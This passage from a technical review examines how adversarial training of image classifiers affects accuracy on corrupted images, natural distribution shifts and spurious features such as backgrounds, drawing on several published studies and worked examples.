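| AugMix with consistency penalty | 88.6% | 6.5% | 59.3% | 1.9% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty and RLAT | 89.6% | 5.4% | 61.1% | 1.8% |

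The consistency penalty discourages the model from giving different predictions for different versions of the same image. AugMix alone beat adversarial training on both datasets and both measures. Adding RLAT improved the results further, and on ImageNet-100 it helped more with AugMix (2.5 points) than by itself (1.3 points). Adversarial training with a small budget may therefore be more useful alongside data augmentation than in place of it.

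Rusak and colleagues trained with an adversary and still made large gains on the full ImageNet-C. In their method, a second network learns a distribution of random noise that most harms the classifier's performance, instead of a separate change for each image, and the classifier trains on a mixture of clean and noisy images. With noise that could be correlated between neighbouring pixels, a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 50.4%, and its clean accuracy stayed at 76.1%. Ordinary Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength did almost as well, reaching 49.4% on all corruptions. When the noise corruptions were excluded, Gaussian noise scored 47.1% and the learned noise 47.0%. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on strong random noise, with little added by the adversary.

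## Does adversarial training help on naturally shifted images?

Adversarially trained classifiers usually make more mistakes than standard ones on newly collected photographs, mainly because they are less accurate to begin with. Some do better than their low clean accuracy would predict, so a score that adjusts for clean accuracy can rank them above standard models even when raw accuracy doesn't. The clearest exception is drawings and other renditions of objects, where some adversarially trained models have higher raw accuracy than their standard counterparts. Two large comparisons of ImageNet models, from 2020 and 2025, show how much the conclusion depends on the test images and the score.

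### Seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 were standard, 86 used some method meant to improve robustness and 30 had trained on extra data. The conditions included seven natural shifts:

- ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test.
- ObjectNet, the photographs of everyday objects in varied scenes.
- Two sets of single video frames, from collections called ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
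- Two tests of whether a model's prediction stays correct on neighbouring frames of the same videos.
- ImageNet-A, photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline β for effective robustness separately for each shift, using

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

where x is clean accuracy and a and b are the fitted numbers. This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 68%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best linear fit.

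The relationship between clean accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy had to be fitted with two separate lines. Models with lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The adversarially trained ResNets in the collection all have lower clean accuracy than a standard ResNet-50, so ImageNet-A is a poor test of their robustness.

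### New photographs of the same classes

On ImageNetV2, adversarial training made little difference to effective robustness. The table shows some of the networks that Taori and colleagues tested:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ adversarial, budget 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.5 points |
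| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ adversarial, budget 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | "Free" adversarial (a cheaper version) | 60.5% | 0.0 points |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 78.3% | +0.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 62.3% | +0.6 points |

The ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255 has 1.3 points more effective robustness than the standard one, but its clean accuracy is almost 14 points lower. Each point of clean accuracy corresponded to about 1.1 points on the rebuilt test, so a model with that much lower clean accuracy would normally score about 15 points lower on the rebuilt test. With its extra effective robustness, the adversarially trained model should be about 14 points less accurate than the standard one on the new photographs.

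Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. The model with a budget of 8/255 scored 1.4, similar to four networks trained on a billion Instagram images, which scored between 1.3 and 1.6. But those networks classified 83% to 85% of the original test images correctly, while this model classified fewer than half of them correctly.

Across twelve of the adversarially trained networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranged from −0.45 to 1.35 points and averaged about 0.2. Adversarial training also brought no consistent gain on ObjectNet.

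AdvProp, the variant that keeps separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, avoided the loss of clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, with AdvProp and with AutoAugment, an ordinary data augmentation method. On the five sizes from B3 to B7, AdvProp had higher clean accuracy and higher effective robustness, so it must also have been more accurate on ImageNetV2. The gains were small. On B7, clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.1% and effective robustness from 0.3 to 0.7 points. On the smaller B1 and B2, AdvProp was slightly worse on both measures.

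Low clean accuracy is likely to matter even more on CIFAR-10, where each point of difference in accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the rebuilt test. The three best models on Croce and colleagues' ℓ∞ leaderboard in 2021 had clean accuracies of 92.2%, 91.1% and 88.5%. If a standard model has 95% and adversarial training has no effect on robustness to the shift itself, the three models would be about 5, 7 and 11 points less accurate than the standard one on the new CIFAR-10 images. A researcher who compared only raw accuracy might attribute these gaps to fragility under shift, although most of each gap would already be present on the original test.

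### Changes between video frames

Adversarial training had a clearer effect on the tests with neighbouring video frames. Each test example starts from one frame, the anchor, and includes up to 20 nearby frames that people judged to look similar. The model gets credit only if it classifies every frame correctly. Like adversarial training, this scoring uses the worst case within a small neighbourhood, but the changes come from a moving camera or object instead of an attacker.

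Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on these groups of frames with accuracy on the anchors alone. The adversarially robust models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. This category appears to include a few models trained with random noise rather than adversarial examples, so adversarial training may not account for all of the gain.

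Among models that improved on standard training in some way or used extra data, effective robustness on these tests correlated strongly with robustness to PGD attacks (0.84 and 0.70). On the other five natural shifts, the correlations were between −0.19 and 0.35. Models that did better on fog and low contrast tended to do worse on neighbouring frames (correlations between −0.50 and −0.64). This fits the pattern on corrupted images, where adversarial training raised accuracy on noise but lowered it on fog and contrast.

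Despite their higher effective robustness, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate than the standard one on the groups of frames, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points on YTBB-Robust. These differences are the relative robustness τ of a treated model f′ compared with its untreated original f. Writing each shifted accuracy as β + ρ shows how τ is related to effective robustness:

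$$\tau(f') = \rho(f')-\rho(f)-\left[\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)-\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f')\right)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the drop in shifted accuracy caused by the model's lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training raises shifted accuracy only if the gain in ρ exceeds this drop. The next table gives estimates of the drop, assuming that the original models lie exactly on the trend (ρ = 0). For the video tests, accuracy on the anchor frames replaces clean accuracy. The last row is for a single model tested on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

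| Test | Effective robustness | Relative robustness | Implied cost of lower clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, average of ResNet-50s | +4.3 | −8.5 | 12.8 |
| YTBB-Robust, average of ResNet-50s | +3.9 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-R, best adversarially trained model | +22.7 | +5.7 | 17.0 |

The 0.7-point loss on YTBB-Robust is too small to mean much, because the test has only 2,530 anchor frames, but the 8.5-point loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is substantial. A developer who wants correct labels throughout a video would have done better with the standard ResNet-50, even though its accuracy fell further from the anchor frames to the full groups of frames.

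Ordinary data augmentation sometimes worked better than adversarial training. On the single frames of YTBB-Robust, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ adversarially trained ResNet-50 each had an effective robustness of 6.4 points, but most of the adversarially trained models were no more accurate than the standard one. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a slightly lower effective robustness, 5.4 points, but was 6.3 points more accurate than the standard one. Clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy less well on YTBB-Robust than on any other test, partly because YTBB-Robust's categories don't match ImageNet's closely.

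### Drawings and other renditions

On ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained model in the last row of the table was 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart, despite its lower clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that several other adversarially trained models also had positive effective and relative robustness on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of the ImageNet classes).

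The model with the 22.7-point score comes from Xie and colleagues, who also added denoising blocks (layers that filter the network's internal features), so we can't attribute its advantage to adversarial training alone. An AdvProp model had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model trained without extra data, 57.8%, but its architecture was already more accurate than those of its main rivals.

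Adversarial training did not improve Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 models on ImageNet-R. A gain on drawings may require larger perturbation budgets than theirs, but the two studies also used different networks and numbers of classes.

### A comparison in which the score decides the sign

Hesse and colleagues provide more recent evidence, including results for vision transformers. In the 11 matched pairs that they used to study calibration, they also measured relative accuracy on corrupted images and on five out-of-domain test sets. Multiplying each ratio by the average clean accuracy gives an approximate raw accuracy:

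| | Standard models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Relative accuracy, out-of-domain images | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Approximate raw accuracy, out-of-domain images | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Relative accuracy, corrupted images | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Approximate raw accuracy, corrupted images | 0.54 | 0.46 |

On corrupted images, the adversarially trained models have lower relative and raw accuracy. On out-of-domain images, their relative accuracy is higher, but their raw accuracy is still lower. Their relative accuracy would have to reach about 0.66 to make up for their lower clean accuracy, since 0.60 × 0.82 / 0.74 ≈ 0.66.

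The raw figures are approximate because each one multiplies the average clean accuracy by the average ratio, instead of averaging the products for individual models. They would be somewhat too low if the models with higher clean accuracy also had higher ratios. Rounding in the published averages isn't enough to reverse the order of the out-of-domain figures.

The adversarially trained models would probably have a larger advantage on a third score, effective robustness. Across all 326 models, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher out-of-domain ratios, so a standard model with 74% clean accuracy would usually have a ratio below 0.60. For example, the standard ResNet-50 has 76% clean accuracy and a ratio of 0.50, for a raw accuracy of about 38%. The adversarially trained models average about 47% with slightly lower clean accuracy, so their effective robustness would be about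 9 points with this network as the baseline. A single older network is a poor substitute for a fitted trend, so the 9-point figure is very uncertain.

#### How certain is the gain?

Hesse and colleagues mark neither difference in relative accuracy as significant, even at their loosest threshold of p < 0.2, so the data are compatible with no effect on either ratio. The evidence for a drop in clean accuracy is much stronger (p < 0.05).

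The adversarially trained models also differ greatly from one another. The five in the next table have the highest overall scores of all 326 models when Hesse and colleagues combine the nine properties into one score and use AutoAttack to measure adversarial robustness. Raw accuracy is again a product of the two published figures:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Relative accuracy, out-of-domain | Approximate raw accuracy | Shape bias |
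|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (Singh and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Swin-B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| ViT-S | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt-B (Liu and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ViT-B | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

The two ConvNeXt-B models have almost the same clean accuracy, but their out-of-domain ratios differ by 0.18, six times the average difference of 0.03 that Hesse and colleagues found between adversarial and standard training. If the spread among these five models is typical, the average for 11 such models has a standard error of nearly 0.04, larger than that average difference.

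They also report a standard ViT-B, with a clean accuracy of 0.81 and a ratio of 0.56. The adversarially trained version is worse on both, so it looks worse whichever of these scores is used. An average over architectures can hide such cases.

### Does attention to shape explain the gain?

The five out-of-domain sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, a version of ImageNet repainted in other styles, a set of edge drawings and a set of silhouettes. All of them remove or change much of an object's usual texture but keep its shape. The last three are also closer to synthetic shifts than to new photographs, so the combined score is weak evidence of how a model handles photographs from a new place or camera.

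Adversarial training makes models rely more on shape. Hesse and colleagues measured this with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of predictions that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 0.29 for the standard models and 0.72 for the adversarially trained ones. Texture consists largely of fine, high-frequency detail, so this result fits Yin and colleagues' proposal that adversarial training makes a model rely less on high frequencies.

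Results from different test sets support an explanation based on shape. Taori and colleagues found gains on renditions and sketches, where shape is the most reliable clue, but almost none on ImageNetV2, where texture is as informative as it was in training. Among Hesse and colleagues' 326 models, those with a higher shape bias also tended to be more robust out of domain.

But shape bias doesn't explain why some adversarially trained models benefit so much more than others. In the table above, ViT-B has the highest shape bias and the lowest out-of-domain ratio. The two ConvNeXt-B models differ by only 0.01 in shape bias. A model may need to rely on shape to do well on silhouettes, but it must also recognise the shapes correctly, and shape bias doesn't measure how often it does.

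The combined score is also hard to interpret because Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean of the five sets' ratios. Multiplying one ratio by k therefore multiplies the score by the fifth root of k. An increase from 0.60 to 0.63 could come from a gain of about 28% on silhouettes alone, with no change on the other four sets. Separate results for each set would show whether the gain is general, and whether it appears on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets made of collected images.

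### Choosing a score for a decision

For the hospital team, raw accuracy on labelled scans from the new clinic is the most useful score. The team has to choose between two existing classifiers, and mistakes harm patients whether they come from the shift or from lower accuracy in general. If the team has no labelled scans from the new clinic yet, relative accuracy from a similar change of clinic could help it estimate how far accuracy will fall.

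Effective robustness is more useful to researchers developing training methods. A method with high effective robustness and low clean accuracy may be worth improving, because a later version might keep the robustness and recover the accuracy. AdvProp is a partial example. But high effective robustness doesn't guarantee that such a version exists.

A team that expects attacks also needs to measure accuracy on shifted images that have been attacked, which is separate from accuracy on unattacked ones. *OODRobustBench* (2023) mainly measures accuracy under attack. It covers 23 dataset shifts and six kinds of attack not used in training. A model can rank well on such a benchmark and still misclassify more unattacked images from a new source than a standard model would.

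Suppose that at the new clinic the standard classifier reads 80% of ordinary scans and 5% of attacked scans correctly, and the hardened one reads 74% and 45%. If a share q of all scans has been attacked, the hardened classifier makes fewer mistakes when

$$0.74(1-q)+0.45q > 0.80(1-q)+0.05q$$

which holds when q is above about 13%. With these invented numbers, the standard classifier would be the better choice if attacks were rare and all mistakes equally costly. The team might still prefer the hardened one if an attacker could choose which patients to harm, since a mistake caused on purpose may do far more damage than an average one.

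## When does adversarial training increase reliance on spurious features?

Adversarial training can increase reliance on a spurious feature when an attacker can erase the core feature more easily than the spurious one. The model then does worse on new data in which the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label. In experiments on ImageNet models, training against ℓ2 attacks made nearly all of them rely more on image backgrounds, while training against ℓ∞ attacks had no consistent effect. A theoretical analysis from January 2026 gives conditions under which ℓ∞ training should reduce reliance on a spurious feature, but the predicted gains are small.

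### Why a misleading feature can survive an attack

Suppose one of the hospital's clinics sees sicker patients than the others and stamps a bright marker in the corner of its scans. The disease appears as a faint shadow that darkens its pixels by 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, while the marker brightens its pixels by 100. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 can remove 80% of the shadow but only 8% of the marker. During adversarial training, the classifier therefore sees many scans of sick patients in which the shadow is mostly gone but the marker is nearly intact. It can lower its loss by giving the marker more weight. At a new clinic that doesn't use markers, it will then miss cases it would otherwise have caught.

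Real classifiers do pick up such cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite detectors of pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on hospital-specific markers. To study what an attacker adds to this problem, they use a linear model that predicts a number Y from several Gaussian features. Only the core features and some random noise influence Y, but the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. For a model with weights θ, they show that the average squared error under the worst attack is

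$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the model's error without an attack, and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the furthest an attacker can push the prediction. The attack's norm determines $q$. For an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total absolute change across all features, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the largest absolute value of any weight. For an ℓ2 attack it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values.

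In an invented example, a core feature and a spurious feature each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Y is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model has a weight of 0.7 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. A second model has weights of 0.5 and 0.25. While the correlation holds, both models' predictions rise by an average of 0.7 for each unit increase in the core feature, because 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.7. The table shows the most that an attacker can change each prediction per unit of budget. In the last column, the values of the spurious feature are three times as large, so a third of the weight has the same effect.

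| Attack | Core feature only | Both features | Both features, spurious one scaled up by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, if a model uses both features, the attacker has to split a limited perturbation between them. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker can change the second feature without changing the first any less, so using the second feature makes the model more vulnerable unless that feature's scale is large enough. Moayeri and colleagues report that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on a spurious feature when its scale is larger than that of the core features. In this example, it has to be at least 1.25 times as large, which is one divided by the correlation.

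With an ℓ2 budget of about 0.92, weights of 0.5 and 0.25 minimize the loss under attack. The model's ordinary squared error is 0.12 while the correlation holds and 0.32 once it disappears. A model with standard training would have an error of 0.01 in both cases, because it would ignore the spurious feature.

Moayeri and colleagues minimised the loss numerically for a model with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 training, larger budgets moved more of the weight to the spurious features. Under ℓ1 training with a very large budget, the weights became equal, so the spurious features held three fifths of the total squared weight. The core features always keep some weight, because they stay intact if an attacker concentrates on the spurious ones. When the researchers then disturbed the relationship between core and spurious features, models that could use every feature lost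 more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones, including under ℓ∞ training when the spurious features had three times the scale.

The theory assumes that the model receives the core features directly as inputs, so standard training gives the spurious features no weight. This makes an increase almost inevitable, because adversarial training can only raise that weight or leave it at zero. Real networks, such as the Waterbirds classifier that scored only 60.0% on its worst group, already use spurious features after standard training. The theory also treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, which is reasonable for a marker in the corner of a scan but less so for an object's colour.

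### Twenty ImageNet networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested their prediction on 20 publicly available ImageNet models, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. For each architecture, five models were trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. One standard model of each architecture served as the baseline.

Two of their tests replace image backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones and pastes each object onto a new background, which comes either from another image of the same class or from a random image. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. On Waterbirds, the gap is between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one. The table shows how many adversarially trained models had a larger gap than the standard model with the same architecture:

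| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ℓ2 result is consistent, and the effect can be large. When random backgrounds replaced backgrounds of the same class, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy and the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%. The gaps also grew almost steadily with the budget, which would be unlikely if adversarial training had no effect. For ℓ∞ training, counts of five and six out of ten are about what chance would produce. All these counts depend on two standard models, so an unusually small or large gap in one of them would affect ten comparisons.

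Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on a wider ResNet-50. When trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, it had a 50% larger background gap on ImageNet-9 than the standard model, but some of the ℓ∞ models had smaller gaps. They suggest that lower overall accuracy may contribute, since a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose, and they acknowledge that their theory can't explain a real reduction. Five other architectures, each trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, showed the same overall pattern as the ResNets.

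A further limitation of the Waterbirds test is that it doesn't directly examine the process in the theory. Moayeri and colleagues kept each ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds, without attacks, so no attacker weakened the birds relative to their backgrounds in that dataset. Another possible explanation for the results is that adversarial training on ImageNet makes a network less able to recognise details of birds, so the new layer uses the background as an easier clue.

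Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much accuracy fell. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training made models less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training had this effect. They conjecture that when there are 1,000 classes, a smaller change can make a background resemble that of another class. The spurious features would then have a smaller scale, and ℓ∞ training would be less likely to favour them. They didn't measure this scale, so the conjecture is untested.

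### Shifts that break the correlation and shifts that keep it

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shifts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations. In ObjectNet, objects no longer appear against the backgrounds that usually go with their class in ImageNet, and the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to clean accuracy was lower for adversarially trained models. ImageNet-C corrupts the object and the background together, which leaves the link between them intact, and the ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy stayed roughly constant.

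The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper plots the accuracies without printing values, so the size of the extra loss on ObjectNet is hard to judge. Clean accuracy also varied widely, from 75.8% for the standard ResNet-50 to 56.1% with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and 54.5% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. As with the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, a less accurate model can have a lower ratio without being unusually sensitive to the shift. The paper's own models would allow a fairer comparison. The standard ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 69.8%, close to the 70.4% and 69.1% of the ResNet-50s trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. If these two ResNet-50s did clearly worse than the ResNet-18 on ObjectNet, lower clean accuracy couldn't explain the gap.

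ObjectNet's photographs show objects from odd angles and in unusual positions as well as against different backgrounds, which alters the shapes that a classifier has to recognise. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, found that many of the images are hard even for people. He also found that cropping the images closer to the object consistently improved accuracy, so the surroundings seem to be part of the problem.

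The ImageNet-C result depends on which corruptions the test includes. Moayeri and colleagues used noise, blur and digital corruptions but left out the weather group, which includes fog. On the full set of corruptions, the ratio for ResNet-50 is about 0.52 with standard training and 0.48 with adversarial training, based on Rusak and colleagues' figures. A shift can therefore harm adversarially trained models disproportionately even if it leaves spurious correlations intact.

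### When a spurious feature protects against attacks

A spurious feature can also make a model harder to attack, as Moayeri and colleagues showed with a modified version of CIFAR-10. They gave most images from five classes a red tint and most images from the other five a green tint, then trained ResNet-18s in the standard way. A stronger link between tint and class made the models more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. Clean accuracy also rose, but the gain under attack was up to four times as large.

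The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget could hardly reduce it. A model can therefore score higher on benchmarks that measure robust accuracy on images from the training distribution by using a clue that will fail elsewhere.

The scale of a feature may also explain why the adversarially trained models in Hesse and colleagues' comparison relied less on texture. Moayeri and colleagues list texture among the spurious features of image datasets, but an attacker can alter its fine detail with small changes. Adversarial training can therefore reduce reliance on one spurious feature while increasing reliance on another.

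Texture isn't a spurious feature on every test. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. The models that relied more on shape were less accurate on images similar to the training data. The relationship between shape bias and other kinds of generalisation often differed between adversarially trained models and the others.

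### Conditions under which the effect reverses

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a classifier that already relies on the spurious feature after standard training. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. The core feature $z_1$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$. The spurious feature $z_2$ has covariance $\Sigma_2$, and its mean is $y\mu_2$ with probability ζ and $-y\mu_2$ otherwise. The correlation strength ζ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At ζ = 0.5, the spurious feature carries no information about the label. In the Waterbirds training data, ζ is about 0.95.

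Each feature also has a separability, which measures how easily a classifier can tell its two groups apart:

$$m_1=\mu_1^{\top}\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1,\qquad m_2=\mu_2^{\top}\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2$$

If a feature is a single number with standard deviation σ, its separability is m = (μ/σ)². A classifier that uses only this feature puts about 84% of examples in the right group when m = 1 and 98% when m = 4.

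Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues replace it with a process in two stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier to clean training data.
2. Shift every training example once, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin, and fit a second classifier to the shifted data.

They then compare the two classifiers on clean, balanced test data, where ζ = 0.5. If the second classifier is less accurate, the perturbations have harmed its robustness to the shift.

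The direction of the attack depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ budget applies to each feature separately, so the best attack moves every feature by the full ε, whatever its weight. An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole change, and moving a feature with a large weight does more damage. The best ℓ2 attack therefore moves each feature in proportion to its weight, which most weakens the feature that the classifier relies on most. Suppose the core weight is 1, the spurious weight is 0.35 and ε = 0.01. The ℓ∞ attack moves both features by 0.01. The ℓ2 attack, with its budget scaled up by √2 to make the total change equally long, moves the core feature by 0.0133 and the spurious one by 0.0047.

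Wang and colleagues found that ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 0.01 improved accuracy on balanced data across a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, ℓ∞ perturbations helped if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one, but both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations lowered accuracy if the spurious feature was more separable.

#### A worked case

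Let both features be single numbers with a variance of 1, so that $m_1=\mu_1^2$ and $m_2=\mu_2^2$. After an ℓ∞ attack on the training data, a classifier with positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ has a training accuracy of

$$\zeta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1(\mu_1-\varepsilon)+w_2(\mu_2-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\right)+(1-\zeta)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1(\mu_1-\varepsilon)-w_2(\mu_2+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\right)$$

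where Φ is the normal distribution function. The first term covers examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the second covers the exceptions. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the weights that maximise this expression. The budget of 0.01 is the one in Wang and colleagues' calculations, and the last column shows what happens with ten times as much.

| ζ | m₁ (core) | m₂ (spurious) | Clean training data | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
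|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 1 | 96.38% | 96.39% | 96.52% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 63.04% | 62.57% | 57.93% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 4 | 83.74% | 83.75% | 83.85% |

In the first row, the attack lowers the core mean from 2 to 1.99, a loss of 0.5%. Where the spurious feature agrees with the label, its mean falls from 1 to 0.99, a loss of 1%. The spurious feature becomes relatively less useful, so its weight falls slightly and balanced accuracy rises. An ℓ2 attack of matching size would weaken the core feature more and slightly lower balanced accuracy.

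In the second row, the core feature loses a larger share of its signal than the spurious feature does, so the classifier shifts weight towards the spurious feature. Even with clean training data, this classifier was right on 98% of the examples in which the two features agreed and only 28% of those in which they disagreed. A classifier that used only the core feature would have been right on 84% of each group.

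The third row has the same separabilities as the second but a weaker correlation. Averaged over all examples, the spurious feature's signal for the correct label is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, which is 0.4 here and 1.8 in the second row. The attack subtracts ε from this signal too, which at ε = 0.01 reduces it by 2.5%, while the core feature's signal falls by 1%. Comparing these percentages gives the right direction for the change in reliance in all three rows, but this is only a rough guide because the best weights also depend on how many examples lie near the decision boundary.

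The possible harm in these examples is far greater than the possible benefit. At ε = 0.1, the loss in the second row is about five percentage points, while the gains in the other two are between 0.1 and 0.2. The strength of the correlation matters much more. Lowering ζ from 0.95 to 0.60 raises balanced accuracy by about 21 points with no attack. Collecting more examples that break the correlation would therefore help a developer worried about a spurious feature much more than ℓ∞ perturbations would.

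#### Separability or scale?

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to separability, but they can't distinguish its effect from that of scale because their calculations fix the variance at 1. A larger μ then makes a feature both more separable and harder for an attacker to erase. Multiplying a feature and its noise by ten would change its scale without changing its separability.

Doing this to the spurious feature in the first row of the table leaves m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 1, but an attack of 0.01 has a tenth of its former effect on that feature. The core feature then loses a larger share of its signal than the spurious feature does, and balanced accuracy falls slightly instead of rising. The scale of each feature relative to the budget can therefore determine whether balanced accuracy rises or falls, even when neither feature's separability changes. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues'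 condition for ℓ∞ training.

### How far the two analyses disagree

The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both predict harm from ℓ∞ training when the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label and hard to erase, and neither gives much reason to expect a benefit from ℓ2 training. They differ mainly on ℓ∞ training when the spurious feature is easy to erase. The feature's weight stays at zero in Moayeri and colleagues' theory, but in Wang and colleagues' model it starts above zero and can fall. A starting weight above zero is more realistic, and it may explain why the wider ResNet-50s relied less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training.

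However, Wang and colleagues tested their predictions only on linear classifiers and synthetic data with two features. Their two-stage process also doesn't update the perturbations against the second classifier. When they ran adversarial training with new perturbations at every step, they found a similar pattern of gains and losses, which supports the two-stage simplification for linear classifiers. But a deep network learns its own features, and an attack may change which features it learns as well as how much weight each one gets.

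Moayeri and colleagues' experiments are therefore the better evidence about real networks, particularly for ℓ2 training. Their mixed results for ℓ∞ training fit both theories, because nobody has measured the scale or separability of the backgrounds in those tests.

### What a test on real data would need to measure

A direct test would adversarially train networks on a dataset with a known spurious feature, instead of adding a final layer to networks trained on ImageNet. Waterbirds is one candidate. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also uses ISIC, which contains skin images with artefacts from how they were taken, and a version of MNIST with coloured digits. Coloured digits would be the easiest to control, because researchers could set ζ by changing the share of exceptions and the scale by changing the strength of the colour.

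They would also need to measure each feature before adversarial training. They could estimate separability on Waterbirds by training one classifier on birds with the background removed and another on backgrounds alone, then comparing their accuracy. They could estimate scale by finding the smallest change, in the norm used for adversarial training, that makes each classifier fail. Measuring the features inside a trained network may be less informative. *FiLoRA* (2026), a paper on controlling which features a model uses, compared how well a network's internal representations separated the labels when only core or only spurious features were available, and found a marginal difference by one of its two measures.

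A test should measure accuracy on every combination of core and spurious feature. *Discovering Latent Groups* mainly reports worst-group accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' prediction concerns the average over balanced groups. One can rise while the other falls, so the test should report both. It should also compare against standard models of similar clean accuracy and use several random seeds, which are essential if the true gains are as small as those in the table.

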